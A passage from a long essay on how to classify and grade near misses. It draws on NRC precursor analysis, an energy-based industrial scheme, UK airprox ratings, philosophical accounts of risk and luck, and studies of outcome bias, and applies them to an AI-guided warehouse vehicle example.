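If a fault raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 per year to 1 in 1,000 per year and lasted a month, the increase in probability would be about 8×10⁻⁵. When a plant has both a disturbance and a broken safety system, the analyst makes both calculations and the NRC uses the higher result.

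The NRC normally classifies an event as a "precursor" at 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. It raises this threshold for some disturbances so that routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment was available are not counted as precursors. It calls a precursor "important" at 10⁻⁴ and "significant" at 10⁻³, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

The most recent significant precursor in the NRC's July 2024 list dates from February 2002 and concerns the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Nozzles in the head of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the head had deteriorated. If the vessel had lost its coolant, debris might have clogged the sump that supplies water for recirculation, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have worked poorly. Staff discovered these faults on different dates, but the NRC analysed them together and gave them a single score of 6×10⁻³, about 1 in 170.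 That was twice the score for Wolf Creek, where an accident sequence had started. No sequence had started at Davis-Besse, so on Gnoni and Saleh's strict reading it was a dangerous condition and not a near miss.

Analysing faults together matters because two tolerable faults can be dangerous if they overlap. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. The other generator was out of service for maintenance for five days of that month, so the plant had lost both during those days. The failed test or the maintenance record alone would not show this. A separate NRC programme grades individual failings by plant operators, usually considering each one alone, and can miss such overlaps.

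The method still involves judgement. In September 1979, during Hurricane David, the St. Lucie plant in Florida lost its grid supply and one emergency generator failed. The reactor was already shut down, which made the situation less dangerous. The analysts assumed a probability of 0.75 that the same event could have happened with the reactor running, and scored the event at 3×10⁻³. They therefore varied the state of the plant as well as the performance of its barriers.

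The models also leave out some routes to an accident, and an event's score can be too low if the most plausible one is missing. Most models still do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts assess these separately and often only roughly. One of the highest scores on the NRC's list, 4×10⁻¹, is for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a tray of cables, and the fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and high winds by 2020.

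### Energy and direct controls

US electric companies have developed a method that needs no probabilities. Hallowell (2023) describes it in *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model*, written for the Edison Electric Institute, the companies' trade association. Recorded injuries had fallen over a decade, but the rate of deaths and serious injuries had levelled off, so the companies wanted to study events that could have killed someone. Hallowell's team decided that analysts should consider whether death or serious injury was the *most likely* outcome, to keep them from imagining a fatal version of every event.

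The method rests on the idea that serious injuries result from contact with large amounts of energy, whether from motion, height, electricity, heat or another source. The analyst answers four yes-or-no questions:

1. **Was high energy present?** Common hazards count automatically, such as work at a height of 4 feet or more, contact with 50 volts, and most moving vehicles near people on foot. For other moving or falling objects, the analyst works out the energy from a graph.
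2. **Was there a high-energy incident?** The energy must have escaped control, and it must have touched a worker or come within 6 feet (1.8 m). If the worker had no clear escape route, any distance counts.
3. **Was anyone seriously injured?** The Institute publishes a list of injuries that qualify.
4. **Was a direct control present?** This is a safeguard aimed at the particular energy source that works when people install and use it properly, even if someone makes a mistake during the job. A machine guard qualifies, but training and warning signs do not.

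The answers place each event in one of seven classes.

| Class | High energy | High-energy incident | Direct control | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy serious injury or death | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Potential serious injury or death | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exposure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Success | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Low-energy serious injury or death | No | No | Not applicable | Yes |
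| Low severity | No | No | Not applicable | No |

A worker 100 feet up a tower illustrates the middle rows. If he loses his balance and his harness catches him, the event is "capacity". If he loses his balance with the harness unattached but recovers a foot from the edge, it is a potential serious injury or death. If a colleague notices the unattached harness and stops the work before the worker stumbles, it is an "exposure".

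The safety leaders on Hallowell's team disagreed about how to classify the case of a worker who fell from 20 feet and was unhurt because his fall-arrest system worked. Half regarded it as a potential death, and half thought the equipment had removed the danger. They agreed that it was not a success, and settled the dispute by putting it in a new class, "capacity". Hallowell thinks companies should investigate a potential death as thoroughly as an actual one, and give lower priority to capacity, exposure and success.

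The energy threshold is unclear, even though the format requires a yes-or-no answer. Hallowell's main text defines high energy as more than 500 foot-pounds, about 680 joules (J). An appendix gives 1,500 J as the level above which a serious injury or death is most likely, and describes injuries between 500 and 1,500 J as most likely to need medical treatment or time off work. An event at 1,000 J is therefore high energy by the main text's figure but not by the appendix's.

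### Grading the warehouse vehicle

The 900 kg warehouse vehicle falls in exactly this range. Its kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

At 2 m/s, a fast walking pace, the vehicle's kinetic energy is 1,800 J. At 1.5 m/s it is about 1,010 J, which is below the 1,500 J threshold. The vehicle crosses that threshold at about 1.8 m/s. Both energies exceed the 500 foot-pound threshold, and the vehicle would have to slow to about 1.2 m/s to get below it.

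An analyst following Hallowell's instructions would not normally need this calculation, because moving equipment near workers on foot automatically counts as high energy. That rule is sensible here because kinetic energy is a poor measure of the danger of crushing. At 0.5 m/s the vehicle has only about 110 J of kinetic energy, but if its motor keeps pushing, it could still crush a worker against a rack.

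In Case A, the laser scanner stops the vehicle. If the vehicle stops a metre from the worker, the event is "capacity", provided the scanner qualifies as a direct control. If it stops three metres away and she has room to escape, there was no high-energy incident and the event is a "success". If someone had disabled the scanner and the worker had jumped clear at the last moment, as in Case B, the event would be a potential serious injury or death.

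A calculation like the NRC's can put numbers on the difference. Take the initiating event to be a fault that leaves the vision model unable to recognise people during one trip down the aisle. Assume a chance of 0.2 that a worker is in the vehicle's path, 0.01 that the scanner fails to stop it, and 0.5 that the worker cannot get clear. These figures are invented. If the scanner was in service, the conditional probability that the vehicle hits someone is:

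0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001

The scanner did its job in Case A, but the analyst keeps the 0.01, just as the NRC does for a generator that started. If someone had disabled the scanner, its failure is a known fact and the second factor becomes 1:

0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1

The disabled scanner makes the event 100 times as serious, even though the worker goes home unhurt in both versions.

The worker in Case A was in the vehicle's path, so an analyst could argue that the first factor should also be 1 instead of 0.2, which would raise the results to 0.005 and 0.5. The rule about failures and barriers does not settle this, because a person's presence is neither a failure nor a barrier. The St. Lucie analysis is a precedent for keeping the 0.2, because the analysts assigned a probability to a circumstance they already knew. A company has to make the same choice every time, or its scores will not be comparable.

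The 0.01 must also be the chance that the scanner fails *when the vision model has already failed*. If the vision model failed because of dust, which can also blind the scanner, that chance might be 0.5. The probability of a collision would then be 0.05, fifty times the original figure.

The NRC's second calculation applies if the scanner is disabled for a week and the vision model works throughout. Suppose the vision fault occurs on average once in ten weeks. The added probability of a collision is then 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.001), or about 0.01. On these assumptions, an uneventful week without the scanner is about ten times as serious as a vision failure with the scanner working. A company that logged only events in which the vehicle had to brake would miss the week without the scanner.

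ERC gives a similar ranking if a company applies it outside aviation. The most credible accident would kill or seriously injure one worker, which belongs in the "major" row.

| Method | Scanner in service, stops the vehicle a metre from the worker | Scanner disabled, worker gets clear |
|---|---|---|
| Event Risk Classification | 10 or 21 | 100 or 500 |
| Probability calculation | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Energy and direct controls | Capacity | Potential serious injury or death |

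The ERC row gives a range because analysts can judge the same barriers differently. One analyst might rate a scanner that fails one time in 100 as effective, while another might rate it as limited. With the scanner disabled, the analyst has to decide whether a worker's chance to jump aside counts as a minimal barrier or as none.

### What each method needs to know, and where it misleads

ERC requires a person who knows the operation well and an agreed list of barriers, so it can be used soon after an event, before any statistics are available. But a score such as 102 looks more exact than the judgement behind it. The European scheme gives the analyst less freedom but requires more facts, including how many people were at risk and the state of eight barriers. It also ranks events partly by how many people could have died, so a fault in a machine that endangers one person at a time will tend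 to score low even if the machine is very common. Low scores for individual events are therefore little assurance that a manufacturer's 10,000 warehouse vehicles pose a low risk overall.

The probability calculation needs far more information. The NRC can do it because it has a model of every US nuclear plant and decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. The maker of a new robot may have good figures for the laser scanner but almost none for the vision model, whose failure rate may also change with the next software update. Any figure for the chance that a worker cannot get clear is little better than a guess. If that chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the result for Case A ranges from 0.0002 to 0.0018, so 0.001 is only a rough estimate. But disabling the scanner multiplies the result by 100 whatever that chance is. The calculation can therefore be useful for comparing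 events even when its absolute values are unreliable.

These probabilities also have to be read together with the harm they refer to. The NRC would call an event with a 0.001 chance of core damage a significant precursor. A 0.001 chance that a vehicle hits one worker is much less serious, so a company that copied the NRC's thresholds without its definition of harm would misjudge its events. ERC and the European scheme avoid this problem because they include severity in the score.

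Hallowell's method needs the least information. A supervisor can usually establish the energy source, the distance and the safeguards within an hour of the event. But the method treats a direct control as either present or absent, so a scanner that fails once in 100 times and one that fails once in 10,000 produce the same class, though the second makes a collision 100 times less likely. The definition also requires a control to keep working when a person makes a mistake, but does not mention mistakes by software. A camera system meant to stop the vehicle whenever it sees someone might therefore qualify as a direct control, even when the near miss happened because it failed to see a person. A company that uses the method for AI-driven machines would need to add a test of how reliable such a control is and whether it can fail together with the system it is supposed to check.

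## When harm was avoided by luck

Suppose a crane drops its load, and the load misses a worker only because she has stopped to tie her shoelace. Her supervisor could grade the event as minor, because nobody got hurt, or as grave, because only a loose shoelace saved her. The case for the grave reading is a short argument:

1. An event's grade should reflect the danger that was present.
2. Luck does not change how much danger was present.
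3. A lucky outcome should therefore not lower the grade.

Event Risk Classification and the NRC's calculation largely follow this reasoning. The argument is sound for most safety work, but both premises need qualifying.

### Does luck leave the danger unchanged?

Whether a grade should reflect danger depends on what people use it for. Suppose two aircraft have the same brake fault, but one stops on the last metre of the runway and the other overruns and kills three passengers. An airline trying to prevent the next accident has the same fault to correct in both cases, but a court awarding compensation needs to know who died. A single grade cannot serve both purposes, so a company should record the actual harm separately from the danger.

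The claim that luck does not change the danger is true when the luck comes after the danger has begun. The load was already falling when the shoelace affected the outcome, so the worker was in danger whatever happened next. The claim is weaker when the lucky circumstance was already in place. If the same load had fallen in a yard that had been shut for a week, hardly anyone could have been under it, and the danger to people would have been small from the start. It can also be hard to tell luck from protection. Level ground beyond a runway is a defence if the airport keeps it clear for aircraft that overrun, but otherwise it is luck.

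On some accounts, luck and danger are also linked by definition. The philosopher Jaakko Hirvelä argues that the riskier an event is, the less its occurrence is a matter of bad luck. Applied in reverse to near misses, this idea implies that the more luck it took to avoid harm, the greater the danger must have been. A supervisor who writes "very lucky" on a form would therefore be inconsistent to grade the event as trivial.

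A lucky outcome should not lower the grade, but it still carries some information. Foam debris struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the strike that doomed *Columbia*, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Suppose that before any of these strikes, an engineer thought the chance of a strike destroying the shuttle was equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Her average estimate would be 5.5%. Seven harmless strikes are more probable if the chance is 1% (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93) than if it is 10% (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), so she should lower her estimate, but only to about 4%. A single harmless strike would lower it to 5.3%. The 1% and 10% chances are invented, but they show how little reassurance a few escapes can give. An engineer who had not expected foam to hit the shuttle should have become more worried after the first strike.

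### Which circumstances may vary?

The main objection to the argument is that it has no obvious stopping point. Suppose the warehouse vehicle detects a worker twenty metres ahead and stops normally. If the vision model had missed her, the scanner had failed and she had been wearing headphones, she might have died. An investigator who may hypothetically change all three facts will classify this trip as a near miss, along with every other trip that day.

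Hospital staff face this problem in practice. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of incident reporting, a nurse describes someone on a hectic shift who picks up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, notices, and puts it back. The nurse had more or less been told to report this as a near miss, but said that staff who reported every such slip "would drown in paperwork". To keep the category usable, a rule has to limit which facts an investigator may hypothetically change. The empty aisle in Case D is a good test of three possible limits.

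The slight-shift definition attributed to OSHA allows only time and position to vary. This excludes the normal stop, because the vehicle would have detected the worker wherever she stood. The crane case still counts as a near miss, since the worker could easily have been a step further on.

In Case D, the shift ended a minute before the vehicle came through. The margin seems small as a time but larger as a distance, since the vehicle covers 120 metres in a minute at 2 m/s. The scanner also raises the same difficulty as the net under the scaffold. If the scanner works, a worker whom the investigator imagines back in the aisle is still safe. Under a literal reading of this limit, the empty aisle is a near miss only if the scanner was out of service.

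An organisation could instead set a **probability threshold**, letting everything vary but counting an event only if the chance of harm, given the failures that occurred, exceeds some figure. The normal stop would not count, because three independent failures are very unlikely to coincide. The method also handles the scanner, because the analyst can assign it its usual chance of failing.

The analyst still has to decide what to assume about the aisle. The earlier calculation used a 0.01 chance that the scanner fails and a 0.5 chance that a worker cannot get clear. Suppose also that the chance of a worker being in the vehicle's path is 0.2 during the 16 hours a day when people work in the warehouse, and 0.005 at night.

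| Assumption about the aisle | Chance of a worker in the path | Chance that the vehicle hits someone |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, as it was | 0 | 0 |
| As at night | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| Average over 24 hours | 0.135 | 0.0007 |
| As during a shift | 0.2 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the event counts as a near miss under the last two assumptions but not under the first two. The classification therefore depends on which assumption is used, and the threshold does not determine that.

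**The investigator should vary only what the company did not control.** This gives companies credit for their precautions but not for luck. If the warehouse lets the vehicle into the aisle only after a supervisor has checked that everyone has left, the aisle is empty because of that precaution. If the vehicle runs at all hours and the workers happened to have gone home, the aisle was empty by luck, and the investigator may imagine the workers still there.

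This limit addresses the most useful question about Case D, which is *why* the aisle was empty. One weakness is that control comes in degrees. A company can set the hours of a shift but cannot be sure that nobody stays behind to finish a job. Another is that companies have an incentive to claim afterwards that a lucky circumstance was planned. A sensible remedy is to accept only controls the company wrote down before the event.

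### The verdict on the empty aisle

The best rule combines the last two limits. The analyst treats the failures that occurred as fixed and gives each planned control its usual reliability, as the NRC does with barriers that worked. The analyst also gives each uncontrolled circumstance its usual frequency during the hours when the machine may run. The organisation can then apply a threshold to the result.

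Under this rule, Case D is a near miss for a worker's life if the vehicle was allowed to use the aisle during the shift and the fault affected that one trip. The workers' absence was a coincidence, so the analyst uses a figure from normal operation. That figure is the 24-hour average of 0.135 if the vehicle runs around the clock, or 0.2 if it runs only during shifts and was finishing its last trip. With 0.2, Case D gets the same score as Case A would with that figure. Equal scores make sense even though a worker was in the vehicle's path in Case A, because both events involve the same failure in the same place, and workers may be in the aisle the next time it happens.

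The verdict changes if the warehouse had a rule to keep the vehicle out until everyone had left. The analyst would then ask how often people break that rule. If a worker stays behind once in 1,000 evenings, the chance of a collision falls to 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 5 in a million, and the event no longer meets a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

It also changes if the vision model has had the fault since its last update. Every trip through every empty aisle would then be a near miss, and a fleet of vehicles could produce thousands of them in a night. It makes more sense to record one hazardous condition and grade it, like the week without the scanner, by the probability of harm it added. Either way, nobody sees anything happen, so unless someone replays the camera images, the fault in Case D will stay unknown until the aisle is occupied.

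### Probability and closeness

Another approach is to ask how close the harm was instead of how probable it was. In *Risk* (2015), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that the standard probability-based account of risk misses a particular kind of risk. His "modal" account ranks possible situations by how much they differ from the actual one. On this account, a harm is risky if it happens in a situation that differs only a little from ours.

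Pritchard supports this with two examples about a hidden bomb. In one, the bomb explodes only if a certain set of numbers comes up in the next national lottery. In the other, it explodes only if several absurd things all happen, including a hopeless horse winning the Grand National by a vast distance and the Queen breaking into Polish during a speech. The odds are about 14 million to one in both examples. Pritchard still considers the lottery bomb riskier, because only a few balls would have to fall differently to set it off.

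Many people share his reaction, and it gets something right about near misses. The worker with the loose shoelace survived by a step, and the proportion of workers who stop to tie their shoes seems irrelevant. OSHA's wording about a slight shift is also a test of closeness.

But closeness is a poor guide to where a company should spend its effort. *Three conceptions of risk* points out that a win in a fair lottery is equally close however many tickets there are, but becomes less probable as the number of tickets grows. Suppose two scanners each fail if a single electronic component glitches, but one fails once in 100 encounters and the other once in a million. The change needed to cause a failure is equally small in both, so they are equally risky in the modal sense, yet a safety engineer would want to fix the first long before the second.

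Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, conclude that the modal account does not suit the purposes for which people need a notion of risk. One of their objections is that no situation is closer to the actual one than itself, so anything that actually happens counts as maximally risky, even a freak accident. Under this account, if the warehouse vehicle hits a worker after a one-in-a-billion run of failures, the risk was at its maximum, but if the last failure does not occur, the risk was lower. The outcome therefore affects the grade, which is what the argument about luck was meant to prevent.

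Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Are all truths maximally risky?*, Grossi defends the odd consequence but keeps probability as a second legitimate notion of risk. Pritchard has replied to the objection, but *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) maintains that it still stands. Di Yang argues that modal accounts of luck reduce to probability. Smith's *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026) responds to a newer proposal for a unified theory.

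Ebert and colleagues suggest keeping probability and adding a notion of *normalcy*. Roughly, a harm is riskier in this sense the less explanation it would need if it occurred. People would want to know why a reliable scanner failed, but not why a worker walked down an aisle at 5 p.m. instead of 5.01. Normalcy separates these cases better than closeness does. A scanner failing and a worker arriving slightly later are both small changes, but only the worker's timing varies from day to day without anything having gone wrong. An investigator with no figures could use this test to decide which circumstances to treat as luck.

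### What people mean by "almost"

In everyday speech, "near miss" suggests that an accident *almost* happened. In *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (1990), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey examined how people use "almost". They distinguished the chances people assign to an outcome beforehand from the impression they form as the episode unfolds. A long shot who leads a race until the final stretch "almost won" despite her poor chances at the start, but a favourite who trails throughout did not, even if her chances had been excellent.

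This explains why Case D feels so different from Case B. In Case B the vehicle heads straight for a worker, who jumps clear, and anyone watching would say that it almost hit her. Case D has no such moment. How close an event looks is a reasonable guide to how far the sequence advanced, but not to how likely the same fault is to kill someone in future.

Gambling experiments suggest that people can feel that something almost happened even when the feeling carries no information about danger. In *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling*, participants played a wheel of fortune that sometimes stopped just beside a winning or losing segment. Judges coded participants' comments after the spins on a scale from −1, for thoughts of a worse outcome, to +1, for thoughts of a better one. Near-losses averaged −0.82 and near-wins +0.70. On a fair wheel, stopping beside the losing segment is no evidence about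 the chance of landing on it next time. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* found that people felt luckier after a near-loss than after stopping far from any win or loss, by 0.68 points on the rating scale, but did not change how much they bet. Small stakes in a laboratory may not tell us much about industrial safety, but answers to "Did an accident almost happen?" on a report form will depend partly on how dramatic the event looked.

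### Providence in the airprox categories

The UK Airprox Board grades events in which aircraft come too close to each other, and its scale shows how a closeness test works in practice. Categories A to D are international, and the Board added E in 2011 to separate harmless reports from those in which safety had suffered. The descriptions below come from the Board's guidelines for members, *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019).

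| Category | Meaning | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious risk of collision | Providence played a major part, and the pilots did not see the other aircraft or could not act in time to make a real difference |
| B | Safety not assured | Chance, misjudgement or inaction cut the margins far below normal, or a pilot averted a likely collision only at the last minute |
| C | No risk of collision, but safety degraded | Early sighting, information or action, or fortunate circumstances, kept the aircraft from getting close |
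| D | Risk not determined | Too little evidence, or evidence that conflicts |
| E | No risk of collision and normal safety | Someone made a valid report, but the event was benign |

The Board places a near miss in its most serious category when only luck prevented a collision. It does not count the pilots' survival in their favor, because nothing they did prevented the collision.

Luck counts differently in category C. Suppose two pilots are on converging courses and neither has seen the other. If one turns for an unrelated reason while they are still far apart, luck has kept them from getting close, and the event could be a C. If they carry on and miss by a few metres, it is an A. The pilots were equally unaware in both events, and the same failure to look out could kill them next time. The Board's scale therefore rates an event as less serious when luck keeps the aircraft apart early, but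 not when it does so at the last moment.

The difference follows from a rule about evidence. Under the guidelines, members have "no room for speculation on what might have happened" if something else had also happened. The UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings* repeats that the rating rests on what took place. The rule can't exclude every judgement about what might have happened, because a risk of collision is one. It stops members from assuming further failures, such as a pilot not looking up when in fact the pilot did. An analyst at the NRC would allow for that possibility.

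The guidelines also limit the rating to the risk of a collision, not its consequences. Two gliders that pass within a few metres of each other can get an A, and so can two full airliners. Anyone using the scale who wants to know how many people might have died would have to record that separately.

These restrictions help a committee reach consistent decisions from radar tracks and pilots' reports. They also keep the top categories fairly small. The UK Airprox Board's *Assessment Summary Sheet* (2026) shows that on 11 February 2026 the Board assessed 23 events and rated 2 as A, 6 as B, 12 as C and 3 as E. One of the As involved a paraglider and a light aircraft. The Board's *UKAB factsheet* calls A and B the "risk-bearing" categories, so about a third of the events assessed that month were risk-bearing.

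A robot manufacturer that adopted the scale would get a workable record of close encounters. Case D would not appear in it, because an airprox requires two aircraft and the warehouse equivalent requires a vehicle and a person.

### How people judge lucky escapes

Even people applying a good rule may find it hard to disregard a good outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They gave the near-miss manager ratings similar to those of the successful one, and both differed significantly from the ratings of the manager whose mission failed.

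The near miss and the failure followed from the same decisions and differed only by chance. Participants still judged the near-miss manager more favourably and as more deserving of promotion, according to the summary in *Management Insights* (2008). An organisation that judges managers this way will promote people who take bad risks and are lucky.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley examined what people do after learning of a near miss. In one experiment, described in their supplement, both groups saw data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They *felt* the situation was less risky, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

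Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had rightly treated a harmless outcome as evidence of safety, but concluded that the change was mainly in how the risk felt. If participants had been reasoning like the engineer with the foam strikes, their estimate of the probability should have fallen. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people estimate the probability by following rules, while the feeling of risk comes from association.

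Expertise does not seem to protect people from the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes hurricane research in which members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters both chose less insurance after a near miss than people without that experience, and some chose none. Both groups were also less willing to evacuate when another hurricane threatened.

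Whether a near miss makes people more or less cautious can depend on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied responses to hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They distinguished between seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which suggests that the system is resilient, and seeing it as a disaster that almost happened, which suggests that it is vulnerable. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw resilience underestimated later dangers and made riskier choices. Seeing vulnerability countered this effect and encouraged people to take precautions.

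Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance, and excluded last-minute rescues. Their results apply most directly to cases like the empty aisle, and less clearly to a worker who jumps clear or a visitor who presses the emergency stop. The participants also made choices about scenarios rather than filling in safety reports at work.

Telling people to ignore the outcome is probably not enough. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, in which participants judged medical decisions after learning how they had turned out. Participants in the replication rated decisions higher when the outcome was good than when it was bad, by 0.77 standard deviations if the patient had made the decision and 1.1 if a physician had. These effects were larger than in the original experiment, and the bias appeared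 even among participants who agreed that the outcome should not count. Neither experiment included a group that did not know the outcome, so it is unclear whether good results raise people's opinion of a decision, bad results lower it, or both.

### Wording a classification form

These findings suggest changes to incident forms, which often begin by asking whether anyone was injured. Someone who answers "no" has started with the most reassuring fact about the event. It would be better to ask about the outcome last, and better still to have someone grade the danger from a description that stops just before the outcome. This would take little work if a company did it only for the few events that might be serious.

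The form could ask these questions in order:

1. What failed, and for how long?
2. What was still in place to prevent an injury? List only controls that the company had documented before the event.
3. Did anything that nobody had planned help to prevent an injury, such as an empty aisle or a worker who happened to stop?
4. How often is that circumstance absent while the machine is running?
5. If the same failure occurred 1,000 times in normal operation, how many times would you expect someone to die or suffer a serious injury?
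6. What harm actually occurred?

The question about unplanned circumstances prompts the person to look for luck, and the question about frequency gives a colleague something to check. The question about 1,000 repetitions calls for an estimate instead of a feeling, because Dillon and Tinsley found that the two can differ. Many people will have little basis for an estimate, so the form should allow a range or "don't know". An analyst can fill in a missing estimate later, but a supervisor who has to tick "low", "medium" or "high" will probably report how the event felt.

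The one-line summary needs as much care as the questions, since it may be all a manager reads. "Vehicle fault, aisle empty, no injuries" is accurate, but it encourages the reader to see the event as a disaster that did not occur rather than one that nearly did. "Vehicle that could not recognise people drove through an aisle that workers had left a minute earlier" describes the same event and makes the vulnerability clear. "Worker narrowly escapes death" would go too far, because no worker was in the aisle, and staff who read many exaggerated summaries may stop believing the serious ones.

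## When someone else caused or stopped the event

In Case C, the warehouse vehicle stopped because a visiting contractor pressed a button. He was a *third party*, someone who neither develops nor operates the system. A third party can cause a near miss, stop the event before it does harm, or be the person it would have hurt. In each role, their involvement could affect whether the event counts as a near miss, how serious it was, or only who is responsible.

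### The outsider as likely victim

Whether an event counts as a near miss should not depend on who was likely to be hurt. A load that just misses a passer-by is as much a near miss as one that just misses the crane driver. However, some industrial rules treat the two differently.

*Recommended Practice 754* (2021), from the US oil and gas trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), sorts safety events at refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover uncontrolled releases that were large or did harm, with the worst in Tier 1. According to slides from API (2024), a release belongs in Tier 1 if an employee or contractor dies or is hurt badly enough to miss work, and in Tier 2 if the injury is milder but still recordable under OSHA's rules. Harm to a third party puts a release in Tier 1 only if the person dies or is admitted to a hospital, and Tier 2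 has no criterion for third-party injuries. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) adds that treatment in an emergency room does not by itself count as an admission.

If a small leak burns an employee and a passer-by equally badly, and both go home from the emergency room the same day, only the employee's burn could put the event in Tier 2. Perhaps that's because companies already track their workers' minor injuries and have no systematic way to learn about anyone else's.

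Once an event is in Tier 1, harm to a third party scores higher than the same harm to an employee. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* gives 9 severity points for the death of one employee or contractor and 27 for the death of one third party, the same as for the deaths of several employees. An injury that needs more than first aid scores 1 point for an employee and 3 for a third party.

The extra weight for passers-by is arguably justified because they have no training or protective equipment and never agreed to the risk. But a company that grades near misses by the probability of harm has already counted some of this, since an untrained person is less likely to get out of the way. Any further multiplier is a moral judgement about imposing risk on outsiders, and the company should show it separately so that readers can remove it.

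The term "third party" also needs a definition. API groups contractors with employees, so the visitor in Case C would probably not be a third party under its rules if he had come to work on the site.

### Does a barrier that works produce a near miss?

In 1992 the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf defined a near miss as an occurrence with potentially important effects on safety that was, in the end, "prevented from developing into actual consequences". The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a US report on hospital safety data, cites this definition and describes a model with four phases. In the warehouse they would be:

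1. **Initial failure.** The vision model misses a worker.
2. **Dangerous situation.** The vehicle heads towards her.
3. **Inadequate defences.** The official barriers, such as the laser scanner, fail to stop it.
4. **Recovery.** Someone notices the danger, understands it and acts in time.

In this model, recovery is a second, informal set of barriers made up mainly of people. Cases B and C fit this description well, since the vehicle kept going until the worker jumped or the contractor pressed the button. Case A does not fit, because the scanner worked and the sequence ended at the second phase. It still meets the one-sentence definition, because something prevented the consequences.

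*Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) defines near misses as situations in which an accident could have happened without a "timely and effective recovery". Read literally, this excludes pure luck, such as when a patient receives the wrong blood and it happens to match, because nobody recovered anything. The National Safety Council's definition, which the investigation-training company TapRooT quotes, instead requires that "only a fortunate break in the chain of events" prevented the harm. If a nurse catches the error in time, the event is a near miss under the first definition but arguably not under the second.

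Some evidence suggests that recoveries form a group of their own. Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2010), in *Defining near misses*, analysed how staff on four units of two Dutch hospitals handled 143 errors. Incidents that did not reach the patient differed significantly from those that did, whether or not the patient was harmed, because staff had detected the error and successfully countered it. A hospital that wants to learn how its staff catch mistakes therefore has a reason to separate these incidents from lucky escapes. The study still offered two definitions of a near miss and concluded that the better choice may depend on the organisation. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, found no clear agreement on the definition among health professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries.

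The Institute of Medicine's definition covers harm averted through chance, prevention or mitigation, so it doesn't require choosing among them. The Veterans Affairs definition is similarly broad, and neither definition depends on who intervened.

The argument for excluding Case A is that the scanner is supposed to stop the vehicle. If every successful stop is a near miss, a warehouse where people often step in front of vehicles will log dozens a day, and most of those records will contain nothing new. Van Steen and colleagues face the same problem with software that blocks attacks automatically. They count each block as a near miss because they assume the software was the last barrier or close to it, and they leave the question of how to distinguish expected functioning from a genuine near miss to future research.

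### Counting demands on safety systems

The oil and chemical industries count these events but keep them apart from accidents. Tier 3 of API's scheme covers challenges to the barriers that progressed partway towards harm but stopped short of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. A typical indicator is a *demand* on a safety system, an occasion when the system had to act, such as when pressure in a reactor rises too high and an interlock shuts off the feed.

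The CCPS guide uses the same tiers and counts a demand as a near miss if the safety system worked, or if it failed but the result stayed below the Tier 2 threshold. For a mechanical shutdown system, it counts every valid signal, whether or not the device responds. It excludes shutdown systems that protect only the equipment and do not help prevent a release.

Recording the times a safeguard worked, as well as the times it failed, lets a company measure its reliability. Suppose a warehouse operator records four occasions in a year when the scanner failed to stop a vehicle after the vision model had missed someone. If the scanner was needed 40 times that year, it failed one time in ten, but if it was needed 4,000 times, it failed one time in a thousand. An operator that logs only the failures cannot tell which rate is correct.

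Demands can also show that one safeguard is getting worse while the next one hides it. Say the scanner fails once in 100 demands and the vision model causes 400 demands a year, so the operator should expect about four failures. If a software update makes the vision model miss twice as many people, demands rise to 800 and expected failures to eight. The scanner is as good as before and perhaps nobody has been hurt yet, but the danger has doubled. (These figures are invented.)

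A safety device can also work as intended and still produce an accident under these rules, so knowing that it worked is not enough to rule out harm. When a relief valve opens to stop a vessel from bursting, API treats the discharge as a release. If enough material comes out and, for example, liquid rains down on the site, the event belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

API requires companies that follow the practice to develop Tier 3 indicators but lets each company define its own, because plants differ so much. It does not collect them in its annual survey. The same approach seems right for warehouse vehicles. A scanner stop is routine at a site that programs its vehicles to rely on the scanner for every stop, but it is a sign of failure at a site where the vision model is supposed to slow the vehicle first.

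Case A belongs in the second group because the scanner had to act only after the vision model had failed. It counts as a mild near miss. An ordinary stop for a worker both systems detected does not count as one.

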